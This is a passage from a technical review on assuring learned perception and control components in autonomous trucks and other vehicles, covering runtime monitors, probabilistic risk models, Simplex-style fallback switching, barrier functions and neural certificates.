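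For each monitor, engineers therefore have to add the time it needs to collect data, calculate a result and confirm it to the time the truck needs to respond. The total must be shorter than the time between the first wrong output and the last moment when the truck can still avoid harm. SafeML's 4 s window is too long when a car cuts in. It may be short enough for deciding whether the truck should keep driving at a short gap as the weather gets worse, provided the truck has a safe behaviour to switch to.

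## Putting a learned component's errors into the system's risk model

How dangerous a learned component's error is depends on the driving situation. A misread speed limit may be harmless in slow traffic and serious at 80 km/h. Most monitors take in neither the truck's speed nor its distance to the vehicle ahead, so their alarms don't indicate how much danger the truck is in. The system's risk model includes this information, so researchers have tried to add the learned component's errors to that model. Some pass the monitor's alarm to the Bayesian network that estimates the platoon's current state. Others put error rates from testing into a Markov model to calculate how likely those errors are to cause an accident.

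### A doubtful traffic sign in a platoon

In Kabir and colleagues' Bayesian network, the speed limit is a fixed number. Gautam, Gheraibia and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Vehicles*, let a neural network read it from traffic signs. Their neural network also estimates how uncertain each reading is, and the Bayesian network takes this into account. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, by Razieh Arshadizadeh and colleagues, criticises this approach for not dealing with images unlike the training data, and adds SafeML for that purpose:

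1. A neural network assigns each camera image to one of 43 classes of German traffic sign.
2. SafeML compares the image with the training images of that class, separately for red, green and blue, and raises a flag if they differ too much.
3. The Bayesian network takes in the sign, the flag, the truck's speed and the distances that the two vehicles measure.
4. It calculates the probability of six states. They range from "fully safe" to "high risk", and the sixth is a failure of the learned component, in which the truck falls back to plain adaptive cruise control.

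In all the published tests, the gap was safe and both vehicles measured the same distance. The table leaves out two milder states.

| Speed, compared with the limit that the network read | Flag | Fully safe | Elevated or high risk | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within it | No | 42% | 28% | 4% |
| Above it | No | 10% | 56% | 4% |
| Within it | Yes | 2% | 34% | 54% |
| Above it | Yes | 3% | 40% | 42% |

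Without a flag, a misread sign can make a speeding truck look safe. In one published case, the truck drives at 80 km/h with a listed limit of 30, yet "fully safe" is the most likely state at 42%. (The same entry labels the true sign with the class used elsewhere for 80 km/h, so the details of this case are uncertain.) In a clearer example, from a test with SafeML, the network read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h while the truck was driving at 40. Without the flag, the truck would count as within the limit and "fully safe" would again be most likely, at 42%, whereas with the flag the fallback state is most likely, at 54%.

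### How much the flag is worth

The four rows of the table cover all 16 published cases. A four-entry lookup table would have given the same answers, because the tests never varied the distance or the quality of the sensors. The Bayesian network could do more when several things go wrong at once, but the study does not test this.

It also does not measure how often the flag is right. Arshadizadeh and colleagues concentrated on images that the network had misread. SafeML flagged eight of the ten images in their second set of tests, including two that the network had read correctly. They mention that SafeML occasionally misses an error but report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

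Without these rates, nobody can tell whether 54% is a sensible figure. Suppose that the network misreads 2% of signs, and that the flag appears on 70% of misread signs and 10% of correctly read ones. The probability that a flagged sign is wrong is then

(0.02 × 0.7) / (0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 12.5%

If the flag also appeared on half of the correctly read signs, the probability would be only 2.8%, and the flag would give the truck almost no information.

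The software may raise many false alarms because it compares a single image with the pooled pixels of a whole class. SafeML II, the earlier version for traffic signs, collected a window of 15 images. Suppose that half of the training images of a sign are dark and half are bright. The pool then contains dark and bright pixels in equal numbers, while each image contains mostly one kind. Every image therefore differs from the pool, including those that the network reads correctly, and with hundreds of pixels per image the difference will usually look statistically significant. The misread image that the study shows in detail is dark and has a narrower range of pixel values than its class, a difference that pooling would also produce. Pooling cannot fully explain the results, though, because two correctly read images raised no flag.

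The study is also ambiguous about when to raise the flag. One sentence requires all three colours to deviate, while the formula and the next sentence require only one. If each colour had a 1% false-alarm rate and the three were independent, the formula would give a false alarm on about 3% of images, and the stricter rule on one in a million. Real colour channels tend to change together, so the two rules' actual rates would be closer.

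The probabilities in the Bayesian network also look uncalibrated. Even when the truck obeys the limit, keeps its distance and no flag is raised, the network gives a 28% probability of elevated or high risk. When a flag marks the neural network's reading of the limit as doubtful, exceeding that limit lowers the probability of the fallback state from 54% to 42%, although it should hardly change it.

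The study does show that the risk model needs an input for doubts about the learned component. Without it, the calculation uses a wrong reading as if it were true, and accurate measurements of speed and distance cannot correct the error. A single flag from this input can outweigh evidence that otherwise looks normal. The result concerns the model's structure, and the size of the safety benefit remains unknown. That benefit also depends on how the system responds to the flag. For example, plain adaptive cruise control lengthens the gap to the vehicle ahead but does not supply the missing speed limit.

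### Measured errors in a Markov model

Developers routinely build a confusion matrix, which counts how often a network gives each answer for each true class. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) derives the transition probabilities of a Markov model from these counts. Its method, DeepDECS, keeps a separate matrix for each verdict of the monitor.

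One of their examples is a mobile robot that may meet another moving machine on its way. At each waypoint, a neural network predicts whether driving on would put the robot on a collision course, and the robot can wait and check again. The monitor accepts a prediction if the network's confidence, after a correction that makes it more realistic, is at least 0.8. Tests on 49,000 simulated situations gave these counts:

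| True situation | "Collision", accepted | "Clear", accepted | "Collision", rejected | "Clear", rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 |
| Clear | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 |

DeepDECS calculates each transition probability by dividing a count by the total for its row. On a collision course, the probability that the network outputs "clear" and the monitor accepts it is 180/5,621, or 3.2%. The paper's worked example instead divides by the number of cases with the same verdict, which gives the network's accuracy for each verdict rather than the quantity the paper's formula defines. Because each count covers the network and the monitor together, engineers do not have to assume that the two fail independently.

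The model assumes that the robot is on a collision course in 25% of its checks. If the network says "clear" and the monitor accepts, the probability of a collision course is

(0.25 × 0.032) / (0.25 × 0.032 + 0.75 × 0.579) ≈ 1.8%

If the monitor rejects the same answer, the probability is 9.6%. A robot can use this difference to reduce collisions. Suppose the other machine stays nearby and each check is independent. A robot that drives on at every "clear" needs 1.7 checks on average and collides in 3.9% of encounters. A robot that drives on only when the monitor accepts the "clear" needs 2.3 checks on average and collides in 1.8% of encounters.

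DeepDECS searches for such trade-offs automatically. For each of the four combinations of answer and verdict, the robot can wait with a probability of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which gives 14,641 possible controllers. A model checker calculates each controller's probability of a collision-free journey and its average journey time. DeepDECS discards the controllers for which that probability is below 90% and keeps the ones that no other controller beats on both measures.

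In a second example, a car decides when to alert an inattentive driver with lights, sounds or vibrations. A neural network sorts drivers into three levels of attention, using data from a driving simulator study, and the controller must limit both risk and nuisance over a 45-minute trip. Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers for both examples as if the networks were always right. Those controllers' predicted results differed considerably from their actual results, and for the driver alerts none of the predictions met the limits.

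A monitor brought the controllers closer to what perfect perception would allow. Adding a second monitor, which checks that small changes to the input don't change the answer, helped only a little more. Calinescu and colleagues prove that an additional monitor can never make the best available controller worse, since a controller can always ignore it. But the proof assumes the probabilities are exact, and each additional monitor doubles the number of entries that the same test data must cover. For 43 traffic signs and one monitor, there are 43 × 43 × 2 = 3,698 entries, so 10,000 test images would provide fewer than three per entry on average.

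Checking one prediction took between 0.2 and 110 ms on a laptop. In 110 ms, a truck at 25 m/s covers about 2.8 m, more than a third of a 7.5 m gap. The robot's limit also allows a collision in one journey out of ten, which is far too many for a truck. The guarantees hold only if the test data represent what the system will encounter. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system that is trained in summer and then has to work in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to calculate a new controller from fresh error measurements when the neural network changes.

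### An aircraft that steers by camera

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the same idea to TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position and direction on a taxiway. They modelled each step of the journey as follows:

1. The aircraft is in a true state *s*, such as left of the centre line and pointing straight ahead.
2. The network reports a state *y*, with the probability *α*(*s*, *y*) from the confusion matrix.
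3. The controller chooses a steering command for *y*.
4. The aircraft moves from *s* to a new state *s*′.

The probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ is therefore

P(*s* → *s*′) = Σ *α*(*s*, *y*), over every report *y* whose steering command leads from *s* to *s*′

When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network's output is correct in 67.5% of cases, left in 30.4% and right in 2.1%. In the risk model, some of these errors are harmless because the controller would have given the same command, while others move the aircraft towards the edge of the taxiway.

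A monitor checks the network's internal values for patterns that tend to accompany large errors. If it rejects an image, the aircraft takes another, and aborts after a fixed number of rejections. The monitor accepts 82.1% of the test images, and the network's accuracy for direction is 76% on these, compared with 70% on all images. The published counts imply that the monitor catches about 34% of direction errors by rejecting 18% of the images, which is clearly better than chance. In the model, it also lowers the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

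The calculation took less than 0.1 s for a journey of 30 steps, but it treats the measured error rates as exact. To account for the limited number of test images, Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried to calculate a range for the final probability, but the software could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

That calculation leaves out transitions that never occurred in the data. For example, when an aircraft was on the far left of the taxiway, the network never estimated that it was right of the centre line. If the network made this error while the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, and read the direction correctly, the controller would steer left and off the taxiway. The error didn't occur in 398 images, but its true probability could still be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence. Engineers should use that upper limit instead of zero unless they can prove that the error is impossible.

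### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

All these Markov models draw a new error at every step, although a camera network's errors tend to persist from one frame to the next.

Suppose that when a car cuts in, a truck's camera network misses it in 2% of frames, and that the truck can tolerate two missed frames in a row but not three. If the misses are independent, the probability that the network misses three given consecutive frames is 0.02³, or 8·10⁻⁶. If they are fully dependent, the probability is 2%, or 2,500 times as high. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases because it counts the errors but doesn't record their order.

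Assuming independence can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. If a single missed frame were enough to cause harm, independent misses would give an 87% probability of at least one in 100 frames. With full dependence, the figure would again be 2%. Engineers therefore have to know whether the hazard takes one error or a run of them, and cannot simply add a safety factor for dependence.

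The aircraft's monitor rejects an image with probability 0.179, and the model allows ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.179¹⁰, or about 3·10⁻⁸. If the cause of a rejection persists, such as dirt on the lens, taking another image does not help, and the probability that all ten fail is close to 0.179. Păsăreanu and colleagues report a very small probability of aborting as a sign that the mechanism works well, but that conclusion depends on independence. They state that their analysis requires independent images from an unchanging distribution, and that relaxing this requirement is a challenge for future research.

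### Giving the model a memory

The most direct remedy is to let the probability of an error depend on whether the previous frame was wrong. If *m* is the overall share of missed frames and *r* is the probability that another miss follows a miss, the probability of three misses in a row is

*m* · *r*²

| Probability that another miss follows (*r*) | Three misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 0.0008% |
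| 50% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 2% |

To estimate *r*, engineers need recorded sequences. A collection of separate photographs can't provide it, however large it is.

A model that uses only the previous frame may still underestimate long runs of misses. Suppose that 1% of vehicles are trailers that the network misses in every frame, and that it misses other vehicles in about 1% of frames at random. The overall miss rate *m* is then 2%, and *r* is about 0.5. For ten misses in a row, the formula *m* · *r*⁹ gives about 0.004%, but the true figure is 1% because the network misses those trailers in every frame. A better model includes the cause as a hidden state that lasts for the whole encounter, here "a vehicle that the network cannot detect".

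Engineers can avoid part of this modelling by measuring the dangerous event itself. If the truck can tolerate half a second without a detection, they can count the encounters in which the network misses a vehicle for longer than that. They then don't have to model how the frames within an encounter depend on each other, but the result is valid only for that time limit.

### Separate estimates for bright and dark conditions

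Some causes of repeated errors, such as lighting, are easy to observe. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the aircraft's direction correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They built a separate Markov model for each condition and joined the models into journeys of 40 steps. The aircraft had at least a 90% probability of starting on the centre line, pointing straight ahead.

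| Lighting | Highest probability of straying too far from the centre line |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Single model from all images | 30.7% |

The single model overstates the risk tenfold in steady bright light and gives little more than half of the true figure in steady darkness. Its error rates are correct averages, but it samples the lighting anew at every step, when real lighting barely changes on the way to the runway.

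For a truck, the difference can be larger still. The camera network in the earlier example misses 0.1% of cars in ordinary light and 5% in low sun. With 2% of encounters in low sun, it misses about 0.2% on average. If we apply this average to three frames and treat them as independent, the probability that the network misses the car in all three is 8·10⁻⁹. If the light stays the same for all three frames, the probability is 2.5·10⁻⁶, about 300 times as high. Even this assumes that misses are independent within each kind of light.

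If nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance, Watson and colleagues can still limit the total risk. They look for a condition on the aircraft's position that holds at the start of a stretch and, if nothing goes wrong, again at its end. If the probability of failure in a stretch is then at most *ε* in any lighting, the probability for *k* stretches is at most

1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ

With *ε* = 1%, ten stretches have a limit of 9.6%. Preparing the models for the aircraft took about 80 s. Software can then combine them in any order with little extra computation, so a vehicle could store them and use whichever ones fit the current light. The vehicle would also need a reliable light sensor, and someone would have to supply a model for every condition that matters.

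### Ranges in place of single probabilities

A matrix entry from a limited number of tests is only an estimate. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace it with a range. Their example is a car that brakes automatically for a stationary obstacle, once its camera network has detected it. The method has three steps:

1. It divides the distance to the obstacle into bands, for example 5 m wide.
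2. For each band, it calculates a confidence interval for the probability of detection.
3. It widens the interval, because detection also gets easier or harder within a band.

The model checker then finds the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision that any values within these ranges allow.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested their predictions against what happened, which few studies in this area do. They built the model from 181,000 images collected over 500 constant-speed drives in the driving simulator CARLA. They then let the car brake for the obstacle in 500 further runs, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, and it crashed in 330 of them. The range from their model contained the measured result for every band width they tried, while a model with single probabilities never did. Without the widening in step 3, the ranges contained it only for narrow bands.

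This is good evidence for using ranges, but they do not solve the problem of repeated errors, because the model still draws each detection independently. If the probability of missing a frame ranges from 1% to 3%, the model's highest probability for three misses in a row is 0.03³, or 0.0027%, while the true probability with full dependence could be 2%. The ranges may also be too narrow, because the usual formula for a confidence interval counts each image as independent evidence, and every drive contributed about 362 images. The widening may have compensated for that in this experiment.

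### A checklist for reviewers

An assessor can test a model of this kind with the following questions:

- Do the error rates come from ordinary operation? Images that someone selected because the network had misread them cannot provide a false-alarm rate.
- Did engineers count the errors of the network and the monitor together? If they multiplied separate rates, they need evidence that the two fail independently.
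- What does the model use for errors that never occurred in testing? It should be an upper limit that depends on the number of tests, or zero with a proof.
- Does the hazard take one error or several in a row? For several, the engineers should have measured how often errors repeat in recorded sequences.
- Is the risk still acceptable if errors repeat for a whole encounter? If not, the safety argument depends on the estimate of repetition, and that estimate needs its own evidence.
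- Does the model keep light and weather constant for realistic periods, and can the truck recognise the current conditions?
- Does the model include what the truck does after an alarm, with the time this takes and the harm it can cause?
- Has anyone compared the predicted accident rate with runs of the complete system that played no part in building the model?

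## Limiting a learned controller with a verified fallback

A risk model can show that a learned component is dangerous, but to prevent an accident the truck also needs a fallback, which is a simpler, verified behaviour that takes over when the normal one can no longer be trusted. With a fallback, engineers can let learned components control the truck directly, in addition to reading signs or detecting vehicles. For example, a neural network can choose the acceleration to save fuel.

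The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- An advanced controller drives the truck most of the time. Engineers have not verified it and may not be able to.
- A fallback controller keeps the truck safe. Engineers can verify it because it doesn't have to save fuel or do anything else well.
- A switch checks the advanced controller's commands and decides which controller operates the truck. Engineers verify it too.

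*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The neural network provides the capability, but its commands reach the engine and brakes only while the switch allows it. A safety bag, an older device in safety engineering, similarly uses an independent component to check a main program's commands and block the unsafe ones. Runtime assurance is the general name for such designs.

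### The last moment to switch

The switch has to act while the fallback can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints. A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

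Suppose that two trucks drive at 20 m/s and the follower's fallback is full braking. The follower takes 0.3 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the leader can brake at 8 m/s². The follower needs a distance of

20 × 0.3 + 20²/(2 × 6) − 20²/(2 × 8) = 6 + 33.3 − 25 = 14.3 m

With a gap of 12 m, the follower would hit the leader if the leader braked as hard as it can. A gap of 0.3 s is only 6 m at this speed, so the switch could never allow it for these two trucks.

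A slower check or a wet road increases the distance:

| Condition | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Original values | 14.3 m |
| Response delayed by another 0.1 s | 16.3 m |
| Response delayed by another 0.5 s | 24.3 m |
| Wet road, both trucks lose a quarter of their braking | 17.1 m |
| Only the follower loses a quarter of its braking | 25.4 m |

The switch has to test whether the truck could still recover after following a command until the next check, as well as whether it can recover now. If the switch checks the truck every 0.1 s, the leader may start braking just after a check, and the follower loses 0.1 s. At a gap of 15 m, the current state is recoverable, but holding the speed until the next check requires a gap of 16.3 m, so the switch has to reject even that command. At 16.5 m, it can accept a command to hold the speed, but it has to reject an acceleration of 1 m/s², which requires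 16.7 m.

The switch makes this test by predicting the next state *x*′ from the current state *x* and the commanded acceleration *a*:

*x*′ = *F*(*x*, *a*)

If *x*′ is recoverable, the switch passes the command on. If not, the fallback takes over immediately, while the truck is still in the recoverable state *x*. The truck therefore never leaves the recoverable set, as long as it starts there and the prediction covers everything the leader might do. A simpler switch tests only the current state but keeps a margin. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a switch that hands control to the fallback as soon as the system could leave the safe region before the next update.

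Engineers rarely know the recoverable set exactly, and a cautious estimate takes control away from the advanced controller too early. Classic Simplex designs describe the set as an ellipsoid, which leaves out many recoverable states. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) notes that reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system can reach, lets the advanced controller operate in a much larger region. Instead of describing the whole set, the truck can also simulate the fallback from the predicted next state at every check. This takes more computing time during operation, and the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

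In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use such checks to relax the requirement for a verified fallback. Their fallback controller only proposes a plan for reaching safety, and software checks the plan before the system relies on it. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last plan that passed. They prove that the design is safe and apply it to groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks. The aircraft avoid collisions even though the networks occasionally produce unsafe commands.

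All these designs need a switch that keeps running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the switch and the fallback execute correctly in every control cycle. If the neural network shares a computer with them and crashes the operating system, they stop too, and nothing is left to control the truck.

### Switching, correcting or removing commands

Switching replaces the whole command. In the example, if the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at a gap of 16.5 m, the follower brakes at 6 m/s², even though an acceleration of 0.4 m/s² would have been acceptable.

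A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. It is a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. For the follower, it can be the distance to spare:

*h* = *d* − (*vρ* + *v*²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c*)

where *d* is the gap, *v* and *u* are the speeds of the follower and leader, *ρ* is the reaction time, and *b* and *c* are their braking rates. At every step, the software chooses the acceleration closest to the commanded one that satisfies

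d*h*/d*t* + *γh* ≥ 0

The spare distance may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. If the leader is braking as hard as it can, the condition becomes

*a* ≤ (*γh* − *v*)/(*ρ* + *v*/*b*)

At 16.5 m, *h* is about 2.2 m. With *γ* = 10 per second, the limit is about 0.46 m/s², so the truck accelerates at that rate instead of braking. With a smaller *γ*, the corrections begin further from the boundary and are gentler.

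Shielding removes unsafe actions before the controller selects one. Suppose the truck can accelerate at 1 m/s², hold its speed, or brake at 2 or 6 m/s². At 16.5 m, the shield removes the option to accelerate, and at 16 m it also removes the option to hold speed. The network then selects the action it ranks highest among those that remain.

Switching is the easiest of these methods to verify, because the fallback can be a single manoeuvre and the switch a simple comparison. An aviation standard also covers it. But its interventions are abrupt, and the system may flip rapidly between controllers at the boundary. Corrections are smoother and interfere less with each command, but engineers need a suitable function *h*, and the software has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the correcting methods were slightly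 more cautious than switching.

Shielding suits controllers that choose from a limited list of actions, and it can protect a system while it is still learning by trial and error. Penalising unsafe actions during training, the usual alternative, does not guarantee safety in operation. A shield needs a model that identifies the unsafe actions in every state. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the best way to include a shield in training is an open research question.

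For the truck, switching seems best as the last layer of protection. A correcting filter in front of it can make emergency braking rare.

The best-known example in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which switches control from the pilot, who is the "advanced controller", to an automatic recovery manoeuvre. The system continually predicts the path of this manoeuvre and takes over when that path, with a safety buffer, would touch the ground. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

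In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor called three times for a recovery. Auto GCAS took over at the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue shows that the design can work in a real emergency without any model of why the controller failed. But one rescue is not enough to estimate a failure rate. Pilots also rarely fly towards the ground, whereas a learned controller might continually approach the safety boundary.

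### When the safety argument can ignore the learned controller

Hobbs and colleagues argue that developers can change the advanced controller without repeating the safety verification, because the switch and the fallback stay the same. This would save a great deal of work for a network that developers retrain every few weeks. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, examine when the claim is true. They allow the advanced controller to be anything, even an adversary that knows the true state of the system and tries to cause an accident. The safety argument can still ignore it under three conditions:

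- Before each decision, the switch determines a set of permitted commands, and no command in that set is unsafe.
- The advanced controller has no other way to operate the engine or brakes.
- Engineers have certified the fallback for every situation in which the switch may need it.

The probability of violating the safety requirement is then at most

Γ + Σ *ε*ₜ + *η*

Here Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the system's estimated range, *ε*ₜ is the probability of an error in calculating the permitted set at step *t*, and *η* is the remaining risk in the fallback's certificate. If the permitted set comes from a fixed calculation that is always right for the estimated range, every *ε*ₜ is zero. None of the terms depends on the advanced controller, so a poor one triggers the fallback more often but doesn't change the bound.

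However, *η* has to cover the worst possible controller. Suppose that each emergency braking has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a rear-end collision. A controller that triggers one per journey creates a tenth of the risk of a controller that triggers ten. Engineers who want to certify the fallback without analysing the controller have to assume the highest number of activations that any controller could cause.

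The claim fails if the switch tests commands one at a time with a statistical test. Suppose that the test wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5% of the time, and that the controller keeps proposing new commands until one passes. If all of them are unsafe and the errors are independent, the probability that one gets through is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

after *k* proposals. This is 40% for ten and 92% for 50. The controller needs no bad intentions for this to happen, since many planners routinely generate several candidates and try again after a rejection. The claim also fails if the switch skips its check whenever the network reports high confidence, because a confident mistake then goes straight to the brakes.

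A second result limits every possible switch. Suppose that holding the speed is safe on a dry road but unsafe on ice, and that the sensors can hardly distinguish the two. Let *α* be the probability that the switch wrongly permits the command on ice, *β* the probability that it needlessly rejects it on a dry road, and *δ* a measure of how different the observations are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Wan and colleagues prove that

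*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

With *δ* = 0.1, a switch that permits the command on ice at most 1% of the time has to reject it on at least 89% of dry roads. Better software cannot lower this minimum, but more informative observations can. For example, briefly testing the brakes before closing the gap would increase *δ*.

If the ambiguity remains, Wan and colleagues give three options. Engineers can exclude the dangerous case in advance, for example by prohibiting platooning near freezing. The truck can use only commands that are safe on both surfaces, or hand over to the fallback. The fallback must also be safe on ice, so it may need to start from a much longer gap.

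These mathematical results depend on correct estimates of the uncertainty, which are easy to get wrong. If the truck estimates five quantities, each with a 95% range and independent errors, all five ranges contain the true values only 77% of the time. The proof also assumes a single switch between the controller and the machine. Wan and colleagues say the calculation would need reworking for several switches on separate channels, which is normal in a platoon.

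If the switch is imperfect, safety still depends on the quality of the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues give the reliability of Auto GCAS as 98%. A truck whose switch caught 98% of dangerous commands would have an accident about every 500,000 hours if its network issued such a command every 10,000 hours, but about every 5,000 hours if the network issued one every 100 hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore do not regard runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the advanced controller.

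### When the switch itself relies on learned perception

The switch can permit an unsafe acceleration even when its distance calculation is correct, because it may be measuring to the wrong vehicle. If a car cuts in and the camera network misses it, the switch may measure 40 m to the truck beyond it and permit an acceleration. In Wan and colleagues' formula, this error belongs to Γ, so the safety argument again depends on a learned component. Perception monitors catch only some of these errors.

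Perception Simplex deals with this gap by giving the safety layer its own obstacle detector. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe this earlier design, which uses laser measurements and a conventional algorithm instead of a neural network. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With illustrative values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.3 m, it detects an obstacle 1 m high at up to 70 m. A truck that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 27 m/s. For an obstacle 0.5 m high, the range falls to 20 m and the highest safe speed to about 14 m/s. The guarantee therefore depends on the smallest obstacle that engineers decide to include.

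The detector shows only that an object is present, and the safety layer's only response is a full stop. Bansal and colleagues say this can reduce performance substantially even when the learned components make no mistakes. Lane markings would help the safety layer ignore objects beside the truck's path, but learned components usually detect these markings, and certification standards keep the outputs of learned components out of the safety layer.

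*Synergistic Simplex* loosens this separation in two ways. First, the safety layer can send back a rejected plan with the constraint it violates, such as an obstacle the network missed. The learned layer then proposes a new plan, and the truck stops only if that one fails too. Retrying does not raise the risk of accepting an unsafe plan, because the check is a sound calculation, not a statistical test with a 5% error rate.

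Second, the safety layer may use a learned output under stated conditions. Bansal and colleagues give the example of lane detection, which neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on its output, and they derive conditions under which the original guarantee still holds. However, their definition of independence lets both functions use the same sensor data, so low sun could disrupt both at once. Engineers would have to show separately that a wrong lane position cannot make the safety layer ignore a vehicle directly ahead.

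### Safety certificates that are themselves learned

When engineers can't write down a barrier function for a complicated system, they may train a neural network to approximate one, called a neural certificate. Unlike a ConSert, a neural certificate is a mathematical function and doesn't list guarantees and demands. A system that follows an incorrect function can still crash, so someone has to check the function.

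In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check only the part of the certificate function that the system may need next. Their monitor uses a model of the system's movement and the limits on its commands to calculate every state the system could reach within a certain time. It then verifies the certificate's conditions in that region and triggers a fail-safe if they do not hold.

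The monitor was tested in a simulation of one satellite approaching another. For a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons, a complete check before operation had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average, well within the 100 ms control interval.

For a certificate known to be wrong, the monitor detected violations in five of 323 runs with a 4 s look-ahead and in 181 with a 20 s look-ahead. The shorter look-ahead did not make the other runs unsafe, because a certificate that is wrong in one region can still be valid where the satellite is flying.

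If the check succeeds, the certificate's conditions hold for everything the system does within the look-ahead time. This guarantee requires that the model is correct and that every check finishes in time. The experiment reports average check times, which don't show whether every check did. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that a system close to the boundary may leave the certified region before the fail-safe can stop it.

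The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* needs no model, because it only checks whether the certificate's value drifts in the wrong direction during operation. Its limit on false alarms does not guarantee an alarm before an accident.

In a test with a learned robot controller, researchers introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When an alarm locked the arm's brakes, the number of exits fell to 19. Some of these took only 35 to 39 steps, too few for the monitor to collect enough evidence.

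These results used a setting that raises alarms early. With the standard setting, 40 runs were still unsafe, and with one that waits longer before raising an alarm, 65 were. But the early setting increases the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. The protective stop prevented harm but did not help the robot complete more tasks. It completed only 10 of the 180 tasks with the stop, compared with 12 without it.

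### Unsafe stops and needless interventions

A fallback must bring the system to a state or a repeating path in which it can remain safely. A robot arm can lock its brakes. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can use an orbit that avoids other objects. A truck can stop, but a highway lane is a poor place to remain, so its fallback also has to get it somewhere safer, such as the hard shoulder.

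Braking may also shift the danger to the truck behind. Suppose a third truck follows the second at 10 m and can brake at only 5 m/s². When the second truck brakes at 6 m/s², the third needs a gap of 6 + 40 − 33.3 = 12.7 m, so it collides. A gentler fallback would protect the third truck, but if the second never braked harder than 2 m/s², it would need a gap of 81 m to the leader. A better fallback widens the gap gently while the leader holds its speed, and brakes fully only if the leader does. Engineers then have to verify the switch between the two responses, and the third truck still needs a gap of 12.7 m.

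A car that cuts in 8 m ahead can put the truck outside the recoverable set even if the learned controller makes no error. If the car holds 20 m/s and the truck brakes at 2 m/s², the truck reaches a recoverable state about 0.8 s after its brakes engage. Until then, the truck's safety depends on the car not braking hard. No switch can remove this risk, so the safety case has to bound how often it arises or justify it in another way.

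Pilots may turn off a system that intervenes needlessly. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. In a 1995 study of how early an automatic recovery could acceptably begin, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. Pilots can also select a mode for low flying that has smaller safety buffers and gives them less protection.

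An alarm can correctly signal that a certificate is invalid even when no intervention is needed. In one of the simulated systems in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, a disturbance made the certificate invalid and the monitor raised an alarm in about 47% of runs, but the system never became unsafe.

When a truck is near the switching distance, small errors in the measured gap could trigger repeated braking. Engineers can reduce this by returning control to the learned controller only at a larger gap, for example 18 m if the fallback takes over at 16.3 m.

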